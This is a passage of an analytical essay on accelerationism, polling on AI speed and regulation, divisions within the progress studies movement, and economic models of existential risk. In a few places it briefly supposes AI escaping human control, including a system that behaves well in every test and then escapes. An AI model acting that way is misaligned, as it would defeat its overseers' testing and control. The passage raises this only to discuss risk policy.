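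Coppock and Green also tested whether changing one opinion changes related ones. In their experiments, it had little or no effect on the others, even among political elites whose opinions were closely correlated. They suggest that elites may hold consistent views partly because other people chide them for inconsistency. Their samples were not representative, and the experiments were not about accelerationism. If accelerationists are similar, though, persuading one that AI is dangerous might not change their view of regulation, even if they had presented the two views as parts of one argument.

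### Predicting views on AI rules

An accelerationist's opposition to AI rules follows from more general beliefs. If technology is the main source of human welfare, markets direct it better than officials do, and delay causes deaths, then most new rules will do harm. Anyone who knew that Andreessen held these beliefs could have predicted his view of a new AI law.

We can't make the same prediction about someone who says only that technology has improved life. That person might want AI regulated for the same reason that many drivers want speed limits. Liking technology is consistent with wanting rules for it. In other cases, low constraint can be a sign of confusion, as when Converse found that Americans who wanted more welfare spending were also more insistent on cutting taxes.

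Many Americans seem to want both technological innovation and human control of AI. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults about AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 80 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same about promoting technological innovation. So at least 30 per cent gave both answers, which is about three fifths of those who rated innovation that highly.

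Party loyalty does not lead voters to adopt the full set of accelerationist views either. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, but in the same poll, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76 per cent of Democrats (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Converse described a similar case, in which a voter backs a legislator for promising to cut taxes. The legislator probably also opposes more welfare spending, but there is no good reason to assume that the voter does.

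### Faith in technology without a wish for speed

Some members of the public hold quite extreme beliefs about technology. In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they agreed with the statement "I believe there is a technological solution to all of humanity's problems". Twenty-seven per cent agreed, including 7 per cent who definitely agreed, while 47 per cent disagreed and 26 per cent did neither (Verasight, *About a quarter of Americans think technology can solve all of humanity's problems*, 2026).

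The statement measures a strong form of technosolutionism, so many technology optimists would reject it. A person can think that vaccines and computers have done far more good than harm but that no machine will end loneliness or war. The statement is also at least as sweeping as a line in Andreessen's manifesto, where he claims only that technology can solve every *material* problem.

Most people who agree with this statement don't seem to share Andreessen's wish for speed. In the AP-NORC poll, only 8 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly, while 64 per cent thought it was developing too quickly and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right. If the same people had answered both polls this way, at least 19 per cent of them (the 27 per cent who agreed with the statement minus the 8 per cent who wanted faster AI) would have believed in a technological solution to everything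 but not wanted faster AI. That is about 70 per cent of the believers. The two polls interviewed different people four months apart, so this is only a rough guide. The true share could well be higher, because the calculation assumes that everyone who wanted faster AI was a believer.

The 8 per cent figure is also higher than other polls found. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), only 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 2 per cent in early May and 1 per cent about three weeks later. The questions may account for some of the difference, since 16 per cent were not sure in Pew's survey, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

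### How many people are accelerationists?

Nobody seems to have published a survey that measures accelerationism as a set of beliefs, in the public or among technology workers. The closest in subject is Toscano and Stone (2026), *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a brief on how American voters feel about AI accelerationism, but their feelings about it don't show how many of them are accelerationists. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* describes a study of technology workers' broader values, which were liberal but far from uniform. Workers in roles such as IT support had more in common with other professional elites than with software developers.

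Several polls include an answer that an accelerationist would probably choose. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 9 per cent of American adults wanted the government to prioritise developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security, while 80 per cent wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under 10 per cent wanted companies to develop expert-level AI either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

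The share of people who prefer no AI regulation depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, 8 per cent preferred no regulation to mandatory safety standards. When the only alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 17 per cent did. About half of that 17 per cent may therefore have objected to a ban without wanting AI companies left unregulated.

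Even the smaller figures probably overstate how many people are accelerationists, because someone can choose one such answer without holding the whole set of beliefs. For example, a person whose mother has Parkinson's disease might think AI is developing too slowly because they want a treatment for her, but still want strict safety rules.

### Whether the beliefs include a view on catastrophe

Most committed accelerationists have a position on AI catastrophe, because their movement formed partly in opposition to people who warn of it. The e/acc label does not indicate which position a person takes, since accelerationists may deny the risk, accept it or welcome machine successors.

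Some people may also have adopted the e/acc label without thinking much about catastrophe. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc became popular among many technologists who did not work on AI, in response to wider public criticism of the technology industry. If they joined for that reason, they may have picked up the movement's view of AI risk along with its other views, much as Converse would expect.

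Members of the public may believe that technology can solve everything and still worry about an AI catastrophe. One person who agreed with Verasight's statement might feel sure that engineers will learn to control AI, while another might be very worried because nobody has found a way to do it yet.

### Do technology leaders share one doctrine?

If accelerationism were the normal outlook of technology's elite, its leading figures should sound alike. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) tested whether the 100 richest people in technology, according to a 2017 Forbes list, share a worldview. It compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English with the same number from a random sample of American users. It also analysed mission statements from 60 of the group's charitable foundations, and letters from 17 members who had pledged to give away at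 least half their wealth. The main method counted words from fixed lists, ignoring grammar and context.

The rich technologists used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for the other users, and wrote more positively about the future. Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words in their foundations' mission statements, although education and research were prominent. The absence of those words would fit a preference for private action over public policy, but most charities probably write more about their own work than the government's.

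The evidence on merit is also weaker than it looks, because the list of merit words included every word beginning with "great", and "great" was one of the words this group used most. A tweet about a great new product would have counted as a tweet about merit.

Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite share a distinct worldview, partly because their software distinguished the two groups' tweets with about 80 per cent accuracy. But the elite often mentioned companies such as Tesla, Uber and Airbnb, so the software may mostly have detected talk about business. The topics and emotions the researchers chose in advance explained only 5 per cent of the variance.

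The study does not show how constrained the group's beliefs are, meaning whether members who hold one belief also tend to hold certain others, because the researchers mostly compared the group's language with other people's. The tweets were collected in 2018 and 2019, and public relations staff may have written some of them. The study also did not measure views on AI risk.

### The Techno-Supremacy Doctrine

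*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examined what technology leaders write about AI. Pérez-Urbina coined the term "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for excessive trust in technology as a superior way to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with power over AI, including the chief executives and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and the managing partners of venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

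He then searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that these people had published since 2017. He found 32, kept only authors who had written a good deal on the subject, and chose two texts by each, favouring different types of text, then texts specifically about AI, then longer ones. This left 14 texts by seven people: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

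Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as for or against the doctrine. Each label counted once or twice, depending on how central he thought it was, and he adjusted the totals for the length of the text. He then calculated two scores:

adherence = points for − points against

balance = smaller of the two totals / sum of the two totals

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

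The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy were strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a wonderful future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Leaders can therefore share accelerationists' hopes without sharing their other views.

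The same person's texts could also score very differently. Pichai's 2020 article on why AI needs regulation scored slightly against the doctrine, and his 2025 post on an international AI summit scored strongly in favour. He may have changed his mind or written for a different audience. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not measure what anybody believes.

A more serious problem with using the adherence score as evidence about optimism and risk is that texts score higher for dismissing a risk and lower for acknowledging one. They also score higher for proposing a technological remedy, so Buterin's plan to build defensive technologies would raise its score for adherence to the doctrine even though he proposed it out of concern about AI.

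Pérez-Urbina published his selection rules and labels to guard against cherry-picking, but he does not report that anyone else labelled the texts independently, so another reader might have scored them differently. The rules also favoured people who write long essays. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published no eligible texts. Fourteen texts chosen this way can show that technology leaders disagree in print, but not how common each view is among executives, their employees or the public.

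AI researchers also hold mixed views. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. An accelerationist would probably agree. But 70 per cent of the researchers wanted more priority for safety research, so at least a quarter presumably held both views.

### Why famous accelerationists are a poor guide

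Accelerationists usually act on their beliefs. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Others write manifestos, fund candidates or found companies. This makes them easy to notice, unlike people who think well of technology but don't act on that view.

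Converse found a similar difference between active and inactive citizens. He estimated that the most politically sophisticated 6 per cent of the electorate made up more than 15 per cent of the audience at a typical political rally, while the least sophisticated 21 per cent made up only 1 per cent. An observer who judged the public by the people at rallies would think its beliefs were far better organised than they are.

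Famous accelerationists are a small, unrepresentative group of technology optimists, so their low concern about AI risk doesn't show that optimists in general worry less. Suppose a population has 1,000 optimists and 1,000 pessimists, and 400 people in each group worry about an AI catastrophe. Optimism is then unrelated to worry. Now suppose ten unworried optimists become famous as accelerationists, and ten worried pessimists become famous as critics of AI. Optimism perfectly predicts low concern among these 20 people, so someone who knew only their essays and interviews would see a strong link that doesn't exist in the whole population.

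A survey could avoid this problem by asking technology workers and the public the same separate questions about the speed of AI, regulation, markets and the chance of catastrophe. Researchers could then compare how closely the answers correlate in each group, as Converse did with candidates and voters. They would have to include technology workers of every opinion, because self-described accelerationists would answer so similarly that there would be little variation to correlate.

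The survey would also have to be large to show much about people who want faster AI. If 8 per cent of the public want it, a poll of 1,000 would include only about 80 of them, and percentages for that group would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A poll of 5,000 would include about 400 and reduce the margin to about 5 points. If the true share is closer to Pew's 2 per cent, even a poll of 5,000 would include only about 100.

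## Why is the progress studies movement divided over AI risk?

Members of the progress studies movement are all strongly optimistic about technology, yet some fear an AI catastrophe and others think the fear is overblown. Something other than optimism must therefore divide them. Nobody seems to have surveyed the members, so the evidence comes from what prominent members write.

The movement began with an article in The Atlantic in July 2019 by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. Their idea of progress included cultural and organisational advances as well as science, technology and economic growth (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress*, 2019). They wanted a new discipline to study what causes progress and help to speed it up.

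Collison's website lists some of what followed, including the magazine Works in Progress and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer, turned his blog into the Roots of Progress Institute, which runs a fellowship for writers and an annual conference, according to Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on the Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, works on innovation policy.

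The movement's members hold quite different political views. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters between Collier and Crawford from June 2024, Crawford says they include libertarians, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning supporters of "American dynamism". He says they all think science, technology and economic growth are good and that the world should have more of them.

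### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* for going ahead with AI, without claiming that it is safe. He thinks nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radically new technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks the unusually stable period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so things cannot stay as they are. In his view, AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks, and he would rather the United States led its development than China.

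Being agnostic about the future doesn't make extinction unlikely, because the probabilities of many unlikely scenarios can add up. If there were 100 equally likely scenarios and ten ended in extinction, each would have a probability of 1 per cent, but the probability of extinction would be 10 per cent. Cowen adds that people who think about the future for long become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much they overestimate the risk. If nobody can predict what AI will do, it's also impossible to be confident that the risk is low.

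In For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that Cowen's point about stability counts against trying to freeze the world as it is, but not against developing AI more carefully. He agreed that people were going ahead with AI, and wanted them to concentrate on doing it sensibly. He also pointed out that Cowen had considered recent AI progress unpredictable too, although some people had predicted it correctly, and that those people were worried about controlling AI. Their success suggests that AI is more predictable than Cowen thinks, though it doesn't prove them right about catastrophe.

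Cowen supports research on AI alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In an interview summarised in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he objected that people who fear AI are too willing to give the state more power in order to reduce an uncertain risk.

Cowen's conclusion has not changed. In August 2026, he wrote that when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it down significantly, he answered "Not much". But he now makes forecasts of his own. In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect on economic growth to an increase from about 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in 2023 that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of such technologies.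 The forecast also has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because slow-moving hospitals and offices would hold back growth but wouldn't stop somebody from using AI to design a virus.

### Crawford's view of safety as part of progress

Crawford considers reducing risk a crucial part of progress. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers developed tests and standards for electrical components and building materials in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He credits their work with a dramatic fall in fires, and thinks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could play a similar role.

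He wants developers to test AI models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan precautions for more capable ones. He also wants better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. But he opposes requiring a government agency to approve models before release, and he opposes licences for computer chips or training runs. He rejects passive optimism, which assumes that progress will happen by itself or will automatically be good, and prefers an active kind that takes work. This is close to Danaher's modest optimism.

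Crawford says people in the movement often refuse to estimate p(doom) because there are too many "unknown unknowns". Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, argues the effective altruists' side in the exchange. She replies that most arguments about AI risk concern existing technology and how it might develop over the next few years or decades. Her reply is persuasive, because people who won't give a number still have to decide what to do about the risk. Anyone who opposes licences for training runs, for example, is in effect judging that the risk is too small to justify them.

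### Other members' views

Aschenbrenner has argued in Works in Progress that faster growth makes humanity safer, but he also gives AI risk a high priority. In his reply to Cowen, he compares advanced AI to an immensely powerful weapon and warns that researchers are not on track to control it. He thinks they can solve the problem if they take it seriously.

Clancy, whose newsletter was one of the movement's first projects, takes a middle position. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of differential technological development, which like d/acc puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, might be quite valuable. He would shift some effort away from accelerating science but would not slow science down.

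Other supporters of faster growth are more doubtful about the danger. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please! for readers he calls "pro-growth/progress/abundance", finds the economics of a prominent superintelligence scenario weak, even if one accepts its account of the technology (*Superintelligence soon*, 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* that people could imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, and that humanity would live poorly if it never invented anything for fear of extinction. Few people who worry about AI want to stop all invention, though, as Crawford found when he asked some of them.

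### Crawford's search for the crux

In June 2021, Crawford asked effective altruists on their online forum why they and the progress movement disagreed. *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (Crawford, 2021) compares humanity to people in a car on a highway. Both groups want to travel, and to go faster if they can avoid crashing. People who worry about existential risk want better steering before the car speeds up. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down, so their priority is to speed it up again.

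Crawford asked whether effective altruists would make any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in existential risk. One person replied by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, if the aim is to maximise the number of worthwhile lives. Crawford observed that by the same logic, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would justify a delay of 10,000 years. That person accepted this in the abstract, but others said they would not make huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

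Moral values explain part of the disagreement. Crawford said he leaned towards giving more weight to people who already exist, and wondered whether this was the crux. Delay matters much more on that view than on one that counts all future generations. Another respondent compared the first view to a holiday road trip, where travellers want to see as many sights as they can, and the second to a permanent move, where arriving safely matters more than arriving soon.

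Most of those who replied did not think technological progress in general was bad, but they thought extra money would do more good elsewhere, since the world already spends about 2 per cent of its income on research and development and very little on preventing extinction. Some wanted to slow particular fields. One made a good case for delaying the most dangerous biological research, but thought a general effort to slow AI would be less effective than paying for alignment research. That was in 2021, when AI was much less capable.

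One respondent used a simulation to show how easily the two sides could reach opposite conclusions. The respondent assumed that the quality of large human projects follows a bell curve, and that bad projects can do far more harm than good ones can do good. Progress was slightly harmful overall when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, and slightly beneficial at 0.7. Nobody can measure the quality of human projects that precisely, so reasonable people could disagree about whether progress is beneficial overall.

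Nick Whitaker, who answered Crawford in a series of posts called *The Crux*, doubted that there was a grand clash between the two groups, because opinions varied so much within each. The two groups also want some of the same technologies, for different reasons. In her exchange with Crawford, Collier recalls that effective altruists wanted to fund research on germ-killing ultraviolet light as a defence against engineered pandemics. She guessed that progress advocates would like it because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity, and Crawford tweeted that same argument two days later.

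### Hazard rates and two kinds of risk

Economists have turned the question of whether faster progress makes humanity safer into mathematics. They start from a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a catastrophe will happen if it has not happened already. Adding up the rates for every year gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of survival is

survival = e^(−*X*).

With a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, *X* for a century is 0.2, and the chance of surviving the century is about 82 per cent.

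In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk lasts as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent their use. If humanity needed a century of progress at today's speed to escape that condition, doubling the speed would cut the time in danger to 50 years and the chance of catastrophe from 18 to under 10 per cent.

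Transition risk comes from developing something new. If the first superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, building it in 2035 rather than 2055 doesn't make it safer. Haste could also make the transition more dangerous by leaving less time for tests. If doubling the speed of development doubles the hazard rate, the total risk stays the same, because people face twice the danger for half as long. But if it quadruples the hazard rate, the total risk doubles.

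In that last case, the two kinds of risk combine as

*X* = (state risk ÷ speed) + (transition risk × speed),

where today's speed is 1. The table applies this to two invented people. Amina thinks most of the danger comes from weapons that already exist, so she puts state risk at 0.20 and transition risk at 0.05. Ben thinks most of it will come from the arrival of superintelligence, and has the two figures the other way round.

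| Speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe, according to Amina | Chance of catastrophe, according to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 35% | 18% |
| As now | 22% | 22% |
| Twice as fast | 18% | 35% |

At today's speed, Amina and Ben have the same p(doom) of 22 per cent, but Amina should want to speed up and Ben should want to slow down.

Neither should want progress to stop forever, because a constant state risk would eventually kill everybody. But a short pause would add little risk. If Ben's state risk is spread evenly over a century, it is 0.05 per cent a year, so a five-year pause would raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. The pause would be worth it if it made the transition even slightly safer.

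Slowing AI research may delay progress less than people expect, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how the share of resources that developers put into research affects when AI reaches a given level. If total resources double every year and progress is proportional to the resources used for research, permanently halving that share would delay a milestone five years away by only about one year.

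### Growth that pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological development usually lowers existential risk in the long run. One reason is that people spend less time in dangerous conditions. The other is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. In their main model,

hazard rate = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. The exponents α and β show how strongly each affects the danger. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate if people change nothing else. But if they also reduce *x* from 1 to 0.6, the hazard rate becomes 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 times what it was, and consumption is still 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times what it was. People are both richer and safer.

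If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people grow richer, the hazard rate first rises and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

The benefit of speed in their numerical example is small. In the example, the hazard rate is currently 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years' progress raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and freezing all technology for ten years would lower it by about as much. Such a freeze would therefore be worthwhile if it made the arrival of advanced AI more than about one percentage point safer.

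The model also gives little support for speeding up AI in particular, because in it all technologies, including protective ones, advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while everything else speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also assume that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly. They stress that their result is not an argument against regulation, since growth helps largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they distance themselves from Andreessen on this point.

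Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion has become more cautious. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), in its December 2025 version, says in the abstract only that the safest rate of growth is typically positive "and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth can, beyond some limit, add more transition risk than it removes in state risk.

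Some readers drew bolder conclusions from the paper. The business blog 2PM took it to show that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, and Pethokoukis discussed it under the headline "AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk". Other models support caution instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes conditions under which it is best to spend heavily on AI safety or not to build the AI at all.

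### The arguments of 2026

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen argues that people who expect doom should bet on it by buying put options, which pay out when share prices fall. He suspects that those who don't buy them doubt their own forecasts.

Someone can fail this test and still sincerely fear a sudden catastrophe. If an investor expects an 80 per cent chance of an AI boom and a 20 per cent chance of sudden extinction, the options would expire worthless in the boom, and nobody would be alive to collect after the extinction. They would pay only if share prices fell well before the catastrophe. People who expect AI to become very powerful also have reason both to fear it and to invest in it. Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker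 Nvidia.

Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* Crawford recommends in Hear This Idea's *Jason Crawford on Progress Studies*, had a sharper dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander that autumn. Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate but published a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Seven weeks later, Pinker returned to the subject in an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom (Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*), but neither man seems to have persuaded the other.

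### What divides the members

Members disagree most obviously about how powerful AI will become. Cowen expects it to add half a percentage point to growth, which would make it look like another useful technology whose arrival need not be dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects something more like a new weapon. He is arguably the greater technology optimist, at least about what engineers can build, and this is partly why he worries more.

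They also disagree about whether people can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. Underwriters Laboratories could learn from fires because each one did limited damage and investigators could study it afterward. Crawford's plan of testing and monitoring should work well for AI if its failures are similarly limited or if tests reveal the danger in advance, but it would work badly if a system behaved well in every test and then escaped control. A member who thinks this is likely has reason to want much stricter limits, even if they admire the history of electrical safety.

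The third disagreement is about government. Crawford fears that regulators would block useful AI, as he thinks they have blocked nuclear power and new medicines. Collier agrees that overregulating nuclear power was a terrible mistake, but cites aviation as an industry that has benefited from competent regulators. Cowen doubts that countries could agree to slow AI development together, since they can't even make the United Nations work. Two members who both put the risk at 10 per cent could therefore disagree about whether a licensing agency would do more good than harm.

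People who distrust government should also find the growth model less reassuring. Cowen recommended the paper on his blog in December 2025 (Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*), but much of the safety it predicts depends on governments responding sensibly to danger as their countries grow richer. Anyone who doubts that they will must rely mainly on the other benefit of moving faster, which is spending less time in danger, and that doesn't make the arrival of superintelligence safer.
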